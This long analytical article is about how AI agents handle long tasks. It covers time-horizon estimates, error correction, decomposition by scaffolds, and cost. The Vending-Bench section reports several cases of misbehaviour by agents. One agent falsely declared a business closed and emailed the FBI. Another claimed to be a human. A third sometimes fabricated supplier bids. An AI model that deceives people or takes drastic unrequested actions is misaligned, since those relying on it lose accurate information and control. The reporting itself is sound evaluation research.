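*F* is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience, *H* is the horizon length in seconds, and *N* is the number of horizon-length samples it needs, which grows with model size. She used this formula to estimate the cost of training a fairly small model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. With a one-hour horizon, training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations and cost $200 million, compared with about $56,000 for a one-second horizon.

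Cotra's real target was "transformative" AI, which would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her median estimates for it were:

| Horizon length | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 |
| 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 |
| 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 |

She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She argued that it might be long because transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole lifetimes, so training might need episodes lasting months or years.

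But Cotra also listed several ways around this. Human raters could reward behaviour that will be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Some skills might also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to beat people in matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about 2 minutes.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the second possibility further in the comments on Ngo's post. He expected that training mostly on short tasks would be enough, followed by a bit of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on longer ones. He estimated that training would require around 10^29 operations, and thought Cotra and others who disagreed with him had something like 10^36 in mind.

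Later evidence supports Kokotajlo's view on the cost of training. By 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast earlier, and the summary in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the potential for short-horizon training as one reason. In 2025 AI Futures Project guessed that training was perhaps 90% next-word prediction and 9% simple coding problems or short essays. Yet by early 2026 the best time horizon on software tasks was about 12 hours. At the price Cotra assumed for 2020, her median for the middle row of the table would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output.

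Hardware and algorithms have improved since 2020, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated how fast these improvements and spending would together increase the effective computing power behind AI. So shorter training episodes can't fully explain the progress. A model with a 12-hour software horizon is also not the transformative AI whose cost she was estimating. She based her case for long episodes on learning new skills efficiently, and in January 2026 she still considered learning on the job a weakness of AI systems.

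Training on longer runs, the kind of fine-tuning Kokotajlo had in mind, does seem to help. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), quadrupling the length of the runs that an agent learned from raised its pass rate on five tasks from 50% to 80%. The agent also repaired more errors. The percentages are rough because the agent made only eight attempts per task, and training on the second-longest runs gave a worse result than training on the next shorter ones.

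### How much error correction is worth

Coherence involves several abilities that can fail separately. In the programmer's job from the first section, an online shop loses one order in every few thousand. An agent has to remember its goal, or it may silence the warning instead of saving the orders. It has to track the state of the work, such as which repairs it has tried and which version of the code is running. It also has to notice its errors and undo the damage.

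Catching and repairing errors can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, independently, and the job takes 500 steps. It will make five errors on average. If a single error is enough to ruin the job, its chance of success is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If it catches and repairs 95% of its errors, only one step in 2,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of success is 0.9995^500, or about 78%.

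| Errors caught and repaired | Chance of finishing 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 69 |
| 50% | 8% | 138 |
| 80% | 37% | 346 |
| 95% | 78% | 1,386 |
| 99% | 95% | 6,931 |

Repairing 99% of errors instead of 95% makes the agent's horizon five times longer, even though it makes errors just as often. Even if each repair took ten extra steps, with the same risk of error at each step, the success rate would fall only from 78% to 76%.

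An agent also has to undo the errors it notices. One that spots every error but can undo only half of them is in the second row of the table. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone at all.

### Following a plan someone else has made

The calculation assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

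Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when it couldn't reason before answering, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfectly accurate. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, and making the models larger didn't help. The researchers call this "self-conditioning". They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the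 most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had no access to their earlier reasoning and didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem.

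Reasoning also helped when the models received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini one in 540. Both would look nearly perfect in a short test, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

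The experiment is good evidence that length alone can make a model fail, even when it has mastered each step. It doesn't measure recovery, however, because Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after its first mistake. A real agent could also write a one-line program to do the sum.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a job in which they could recover from most mistakes. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to email suppliers, order stock, set prices and have the machine refilled. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one), but it could keep unlimited notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs.

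| | Average final worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one person, one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

The best model beat the human on average but sold nothing in its worst run. The human was sure they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they played. That is plausible, but they played only once, which isn't enough to establish it.

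The bad runs usually started with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they might not arrive until later in the day. Its attempt to refill the machine then failed. The agent could have fixed this by checking again later, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed and, when the daily fee continued, emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its commands in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them.

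Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused these breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, and across nine models the day the memory filled was almost uncorrelated with the day sales stopped. This isn't conclusive, because an agent starts losing its oldest messages once its memory is full, and losing them might do harm much later. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem.

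Some of the same problems occurred in 2025 when a version of Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that Claude claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It also failed to stick to its goal when staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

The models in the table are now old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 in a competitive version in August 2026, sometimes fabricating supplier bids. Andon Labs, the company behind the tests, thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the version without competitors.

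The two figures aren't directly comparable, and even if they were, the gap between them would be a poor measure of coherence, because an agent could stay on task all year and still earn little if it haggled badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, similarly notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

### What agents do after a mistake

To find out why agents fail, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science step by step, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake themselves in about one run in seven.

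The 30.5% is far below the 95% in the calculation, but the annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it was a wrong decision that led away from every path to a solution. They wouldn't normally count a typing error that the agent corrected on the next line, so agents probably correct a much larger share of all their errors.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This looks like self-conditioning, but Rahman and colleagues observed runs without altering them, so the clusters could have other causes. A hard task would also produce clusters, as would a damaged file that caused errors in everything the agent did with it.

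The clusters of wrong steps are also short. If whether a step is wrong depended only on the previous step, a streak of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in computer use. Agents soon return to steps that are reasonable in themselves, but the damage from the first mistake remains. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct.

Feedback seems to make a large difference. In software engineering, agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. In computer use, they usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The tasks differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly finds that agents spot and recover from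 mistakes more readily when they can easily check their own work.

*ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents in a simulated survival game eventually recovered from errors the game reported, but often left out details when nothing reminded them. One building job needed 37 pieces and hundreds of trips to gather materials. A progress counter helped agents keep going through these repeated trips, but they tended to forget small final steps that had no counter. These omissions are failures to keep track of the work, and better error correction wouldn't prevent them unless the agent first noticed that something was missing.

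More capable models aren't necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and repaired only 16.7% of its errors. The stronger model's few errors were probably on the hardest questions. After corrections, it was still wrong less often, about 5% of the time compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

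A separate checker can make up for some of this. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find the first mistake in a run, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs. The method chooses between finished attempts rather than repairing one, and it doesn't help when the first attempt has already deleted something important.

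### Long tasks that need little coherence

A task's length is an imperfect measure of how much coherence it requires. Byrnes's month-long book summary takes that long mostly because there is so much to read. METR leaves out the tasks that are easiest to split up, but many long jobs are still fairly repetitive. A proof might take a mathematician all day because it depends on one unusual idea, though it may take only ten minutes to write down once someone has that idea.

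A time horizon can't separate the ability to find key ideas from the ability to avoid or recover from errors. Consider two hypothetical agents that each succeed at half of all eight-hour tasks. The first never makes a lasting error but finds the key idea for only half of the tasks. The second always finds the key idea but makes a lasting error in half of the tasks. If 16-hour tasks also need one key idea each, the first agent will still succeed at half of them, while the second will succeed at a quarter, assuming its risk of a lasting error stays constant over time. A test made up entirely of eight-hour tasks would give both agents the same score, even though better error correction would help only the second.

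One commenter on Ngo's post worried that the main bottleneck for AI might be a particular kind of thinking that is hard to reproduce, in which case ranking every task by duration would force different problems onto one scale.

AI Futures Project offers the best reply. People manage very long projects by dividing them into stages, and they use much the same abilities for every project, such as memory, organisation and learning new skills. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook by programming the site, raising money, hiring people and changing his plans when something failed, none of which required a special skill for twenty-year projects. An AI with those abilities should do better at long tasks in every field, including fields its developers never tested.

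The reply is convincing for planning and memory, but less so for recovery. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure with all four scaffolds they examined, while the agents' ability to recover varied with the task and the feedback it provided. An agent might therefore complete a two-day programming job because tests keep exposing its mistakes, but fail at another two-day job where nobody notices its mistakes until the end.

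## Whether long tasks can be built from short ones

Errors build up over a long task partly because one agent does all of it. A scaffold could instead split the task into short pieces, give each piece to a fresh agent and join the results. If this worked for every task, a system that could do only ten-minute jobs could do a year's work inside the right scaffold. Its *t* would then be a very poor measure of what it could do.

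### Splitting Fermat's Last Theorem

Ngo accepts part of this argument. His scale stops at one year because he thinks longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be split into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole. He doesn't extend the claim to tasks of a month or a day. If he did, his levels would no longer be distinct. His framework therefore depends on most projects longer than a year being splittable and many shorter ones not being splittable, and he doesn't explain why the cutoff should be one year.

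Fermat's Last Theorem is an awkward example for him, because Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof splits neatly into parts that different people could work on. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. A counterexample would give rise to a strange kind of curve. Wiles showed that curves of this type must be "modular", which means they have a technical kind of symmetry. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's shows that the curve from a counterexample could not be modular, so no counterexample can exist.

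But for most of the 350 years after Fermat, nobody knew that these were the parts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Wiles's first version had a gap, and he spent a year on it. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had dropped earlier would fix it. Someone who hired a thousand mathematicians in 1900 wouldn't have known what to ask them to do, because a project that is easy to split once somebody has finished it can be almost impossible to split beforehand.

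### A million moves without an error

Decomposition can work extremely well when we already know how to split the task into steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading AI models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

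Meyerson and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model answered with the next move and the new position, and the scaffold copied both into the next prompt. No prompt included the full history, so earlier mistakes couldn't make new ones more likely the way they did in the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues.

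The scaffold also makes the model vote. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It throws away answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, because these tend to come from a confused model. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with one another. The right move then wins with probability

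1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

and the chance of getting *s* moves right in a row is this number to the power *s*.

In the experiment, the model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead needed to win the vote | Wrong moves | Chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | 1 in a thousand | about 10^−456 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
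| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Because the model is nearly always right, a lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes on average. Each extra vote in the lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a puzzle a thousand times longer needs a lead of only four. In general, the total number of votes for a puzzle of *s* moves grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, just a little faster than the number of moves.

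This works only if the pieces are small. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and two answers would hardly ever agree. The errors also have to be mostly independent. When the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run a few steps were harder, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had usually given the same wrong answer at some step, more votes would have made failure more likely.

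The puzzle suits the method in other ways. The next call needs to know only the position of the disks, whereas a programmer who takes over a half-finished debugging job also needs to know what the last person tried. Each position has one correct move under the given strategy, so agreement between answers is good evidence that they are right. The prompt also included the strategy, because Meyerson and colleagues set out to test only "execution", which they distinguish from "insights" such as finding a strategy. The strategy wasn't difficult, since models suggested it most often when they had to find their own.

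At one move per second, a person would need about 291 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to solve the puzzle by hand. Because each move depends on earlier ones, METR's rule against counting separate problems as one long task wouldn't obviously exclude it. But the researchers acknowledge that a programmer would write a few lines of code and finish in minutes. The experiment is strong evidence that small errors needn't limit the length of a task, but it tells us little about whether AI can do what people find hard about seven-week projects.

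Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or none that anyone could feasibly find. They have also built an early version in which agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. It gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, though the way to split that problem is already taught in school.

### Computer-checked proofs

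Two much larger projects in 2026 used teams of agents to *formalise* mathematics, which means rewriting proofs in a programming language, in both cases Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In August, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

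Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for joint formalisation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why simply asking agents to fill the gaps in a shared proof doesn't work well. The agents get in one another's way, and one change can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Several agents may also formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways.

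Prove2Me keeps the statement of each theorem separate from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. An agent may prove a theorem by assuming others that don't have proofs yet. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, and each assumption becomes a separate problem that another agent can solve without reading the original theorem. Once every assumption has a proof, the original theorem is proved.

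Even a long chain of dependent theorems doesn't have to be proved in order. Once all the statements are fixed, agents can work on the top and bottom of the chain at the same time. The gain in practice may be modest. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a Tsinghua-led project with 30,298 mathematical declarations and a longest chain of 458 layers. Running independent tasks in parallel made the project 4.2 times faster, but it still made changes one at a time if they could affect everything.

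Lean can confirm that a set of pieces would be enough to prove the theorem, but one of those pieces may be false. In one Prove2Me project, an agent built its proof on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected version worked. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the 11-day project, reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it. On the last day, one false lemma still passed a review before another agent found a counterexample.

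The second project, formalising the classification of finite simple groups, was bigger. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which formalised it in 24 days and 43.1 million lines of Lean. According to 韩, 15 people had needed six years to formalise one part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem. That part alone could be as much as 90 years of work for one person, far beyond the time horizon of any single agent.

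Agents in both projects started from arguments that people had already found and structured. The Fermat proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents that blueprint as a map with about a hundred milestones. Axiom's staff directed the work throughout, while Anthropic's staff wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional instructions about priorities, such as getting a particular theorem done soon.

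The agents still had to split the argument in Wiles's 129-page paper, including the older theorems it relies on, into almost 30,000 statements precise enough for a computer. The plan could also be wrong. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, and a problem in the argument for one major theorem forced the project to take another route. So the projects are good evidence that agents can split a known argument into very small steps, and that teams of agents and people can repair it where it fails.

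Formalisations of known proofs aren't evidence that agents can find the argument in the first place. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks Claude's formalisation reveals a great deal about formalisation but nothing about mathematics. Anthropic similarly contrasts it with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics. AI can therefore sometimes supply the insight too, but a new proof doesn't by itself show that a scaffold produced that insight from a system that was good only at short tasks.

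### Rebuilding a program without its code

In one software test, the agent has to make more of the plan itself. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced a benchmark that METR funded and developed with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original but can't see its source code or use the internet, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests it never sees. Import AI (2026) notes that this requires devising a structure for the whole program.

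In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. Epoch AI later estimated, without measuring it, that a human would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, a toolkit of that size with more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251.

The April result, even if it is right, doesn't conflict with Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. METR's fitted curve, extended well beyond its longest tasks, would give the model about a 24% chance of completing a two-week task and an 8% chance of completing a 17-week one. Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the full benchmark of 25 programs, the best of any model, and every model failed on the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

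Rebuilding a program is also easier to split than most work of that length. The original program is a complete specification, so the agent never has to ask what the customer wants, and it can check any detail by running the original and comparing the outputs. The forty commands also suggest an obvious way to divide the job. The agent may also have seen the answer in training, a problem called data contamination, which Epoch AI names as an important caveat.

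A METR researcher discussing the group's time-horizon tests wrote that MirrorCode had turned out less representative of the tasks already in METR's set, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. MirrorCode is therefore better evidence that AI can sometimes do weeks of well-specified programming than that AI's general time horizon for software is weeks long.

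### How much the scaffold adds

If decomposition were the main obstacle to long tasks, better scaffolds should lengthen time horizons. In April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR was underestimating AI because it didn't use Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. The post was corrected after a commenter pointed out that METR had already compared both tools with its own scaffolds and found no significant difference.

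The result surprised one of the writers, since scores on other benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, differ greatly between scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra also did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests. A plausible explanation is that a scaffold helps a lot when it removes a specific obstacle, such as lost memory, but makes little difference once an agent has the tools it needs. Claude Code and Codex may have offered little that METR's scaffolds lacked. METR lists both products among the scaffolds it can choose from when testing a new model.

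The comparison does not show how much a team of agents could add on projects too large for one agent to keep track of. The Fermat project is the best evidence that the scaffold can help on such projects, because the agents failed without Prove2Me's shared map of theorems and succeeded with it. But this was one project, not a controlled trial, and the failed attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code.

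Other comparisons change the model and the scaffold together. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines of Lean, while an earlier project had used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook. The six agents also ran on newer models, and Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffold.

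By November, a special platform seemed less necessary. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced the Fermat formalisation with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the proof took 30 hours. The model was stronger and the team much larger, so the gain can't be credited to the scaffold alone. Even this simpler set-up kept the shared database, which suggests that a large team still needs a record of the project outside any one agent's memory.

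### Which tasks split

In the successful cases, an agent could do its piece from a short description, and errors usually came to light before much else depended on them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

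Founding a startup, one of Ngo's month-long tasks, has few of these advantages. What the founders should build depends on what customers tell them, and it affects whom they should hire and how much money they need. A founder could hand over the website or the accounts, but it would be harder to hand over the decision to abandon the product, because that draws on everything the company has learned so far. There is also no test that can quickly confirm the decision was right.

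Splitting a task reduces the horizon a system needs from the length of the whole task to the length of its longest indivisible piece, which is often the planning. Suppose a software project would take an engineer 60 working days, with ten spent on design and the rest divided into 50 one-day jobs. A system that can do the one-day jobs but not the design could do five sixths of the work and still be unable to complete the project alone.

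The AI would also need a way to check its work. If it has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each one-day job, it will get all 50 right only about once in 70,000 attempts. With a reliable test for each job, it could retry the ones that failed, and a person would have to do only those it kept getting wrong.

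## The AI's own running time and cost

Retries, votes and teams of a thousand agents all use extra computing power, and often extra time. Neither counts against a system under Ngo's definition or in METR's measurements, because both are based only on how long the task takes a human. An agent that finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes for a dollar gets the same credit as one that needs three days and $5,000.

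### Why Ngo set computing power aside

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo acknowledged that an AI's results could depend on how many copies run and for how long. He suggested that the principled way to account for this would be to ask what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs. But he expected that the bottleneck in most cases would be doing the task at all, and that a system able to do it would almost always need only a negligible fraction.

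Even a negligible fraction of the world's AI computing power can be expensive. If all of it cost $500 billion a year to run, a millionth would cost about $1,400 a day, which is more than most experts earn in a day.

One commenter proposed extending Ngo's (t,n) to (t,n)/(w,h), where w is the number of watts the AI draws and h is how long it runs. A (1 day, 1)/(10,000 watts, 1 hour) system would use ten kilowatt-hours of electricity to beat any one person given a day. Someone replied that floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic, would be a better unit than watts, since almost none of the world's power can be turned into computation. They expected it to matter eventually whether a system did its computing in a short burst or over a long time, but didn't think this was crucial yet. The first commenter doubted this would stay true for long.

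The thread left out systems that can trade power for speed. Such a system has many pairs of w and h for the same t, so its rating would be a curve rather than four numbers.

### Seven hours, thirty hours

People often mistake an agent's running time for its time horizon. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 reportedly worked on its own for seven hours, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months later, for thirty. METR estimated their 50% time horizons at about 1 hour 20 minutes and 1 hour 53 minutes. The advertised running time more than quadrupled, while the horizon grew by about 40%.

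These numbers don't contradict each other, because thirty hours is how long an agent kept running in a favourable case, not how long a person would need for the same work. The agent could have spent much of that time waiting for slow programs, repeating failed repairs, or doing a series of small jobs that several people could have shared.

METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may well need only two or three hours for a task that takes a person 12 hours.

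Running time is also a poor guide to cost. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of end-to-end physics research, GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.79 hours and $5.33. Astra's cost also varied widely between runs. Half cost about $15 or less, but one in twenty cost more than $90.

### How a budget can reverse a ranking

Running time and cost can affect how AI systems rank. For example, a hypothetical System A might be cheap but soon stop improving as its budget grows, while System B is slow and expensive but keeps improving.

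| Most the system may spend per task | 50% horizon of A | 50% horizon of B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30 min | 2 min |
| $10 | 2 h | 30 min |
| $100 | 4 h | 3 h |
| $1,000 | 4 h | 12 h |
| No limit | 4 h | 24 h |

With no spending limit, B's horizon is six times as long as A's, but at $10 per task, A's is four times as long as B's. Someone who needed the work within a few hours might also prefer A, whatever the budget.

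The ranking of real agents can change in a similar way. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and estimated that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They set no limit on spending but cut most runs off after eight hours. The table shows four of the five agents they tested with web access. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of problems solved, so it includes the cost of failures.

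| Agent | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116.28 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240.43 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95.01 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $37.42 | $1.39 |

DeepSeek's model solved the fewest problems but was the cheapest per solution. The $37.42 spent on it would have covered only about 16 attempts by Astra at Astra's average cost, so Astra would probably have solved fewer problems on that budget. This comparison is a bit unfair to Astra, which ran at its highest setting and might have managed with a lower one.

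These results also support Ngo's guess about the bottleneck. Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved, and it spent an average of $2.33 per problem. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of an expert's time would cost $1,200. For this kind of problem, the AI's cost is tiny once it can do the work. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. They didn't time anyone solving the problems.

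### Giving both sides the same time or money

Giving the agent and the person the same amount of time is the obvious way to make the comparison symmetrical. RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that METR later drew on for its long tasks, did this in 2024. The agents did better than people when both had two hours, but worse when both had more time. PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing AI research papers, showed a similar crossover.

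Those agents are old, and the length of time at which people overtake them has probably changed a lot since. The general pattern, in which agents make quick early progress but benefit less than people from more time, is more lasting. It also limits how much the agents of that period could gain from Ngo's one-sided clock, because unlimited time helps little if a system stops improving after a few hours.

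In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a version of this comparison based on money. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of computing power for experiments, which an equal-time comparison can miss.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two of the most prolific contestants estimated that six of their improvements had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. After adding estimates for the other improvements,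 METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

It then had six models start from the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR remeasured them. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons of these last two models were $2,300 and $3,300, which would buy about 15 and 22 hours of a person's work.

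The figures depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes in the first row, though the difference there is small. METR's set-up was also wasteful. Each agent had 32 chips available the whole time, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The contestants mostly experimented on a single chip. METR thinks a less wasteful set-up would lower costs without changing the horizons dramatically.

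Although an agent is cheaper than a person for the first $3,000, running it twice does not give twice the progress. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same ones. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

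An expenditure horizon exists only if agents run out of improvements faster than people do. An agent that kept pace with people at every budget would have no such horizon, just as a human-relative time horizon becomes infinite when the AI's success curve is as flat as the human one. METR expects this to happen eventually.

In the NanoGPT runs, the older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early, whereas the newer GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars, with roughly equal gains for each doubling of the budget. METR acknowledges that its time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent or a person may spend. This matters little when an agent stops improving well below the cost of a person, but a lot when it is still improving at that cost. Leaving out the budget was therefore a more reasonable simplification in 2023 than it is now.

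### The cost of an hour of human work

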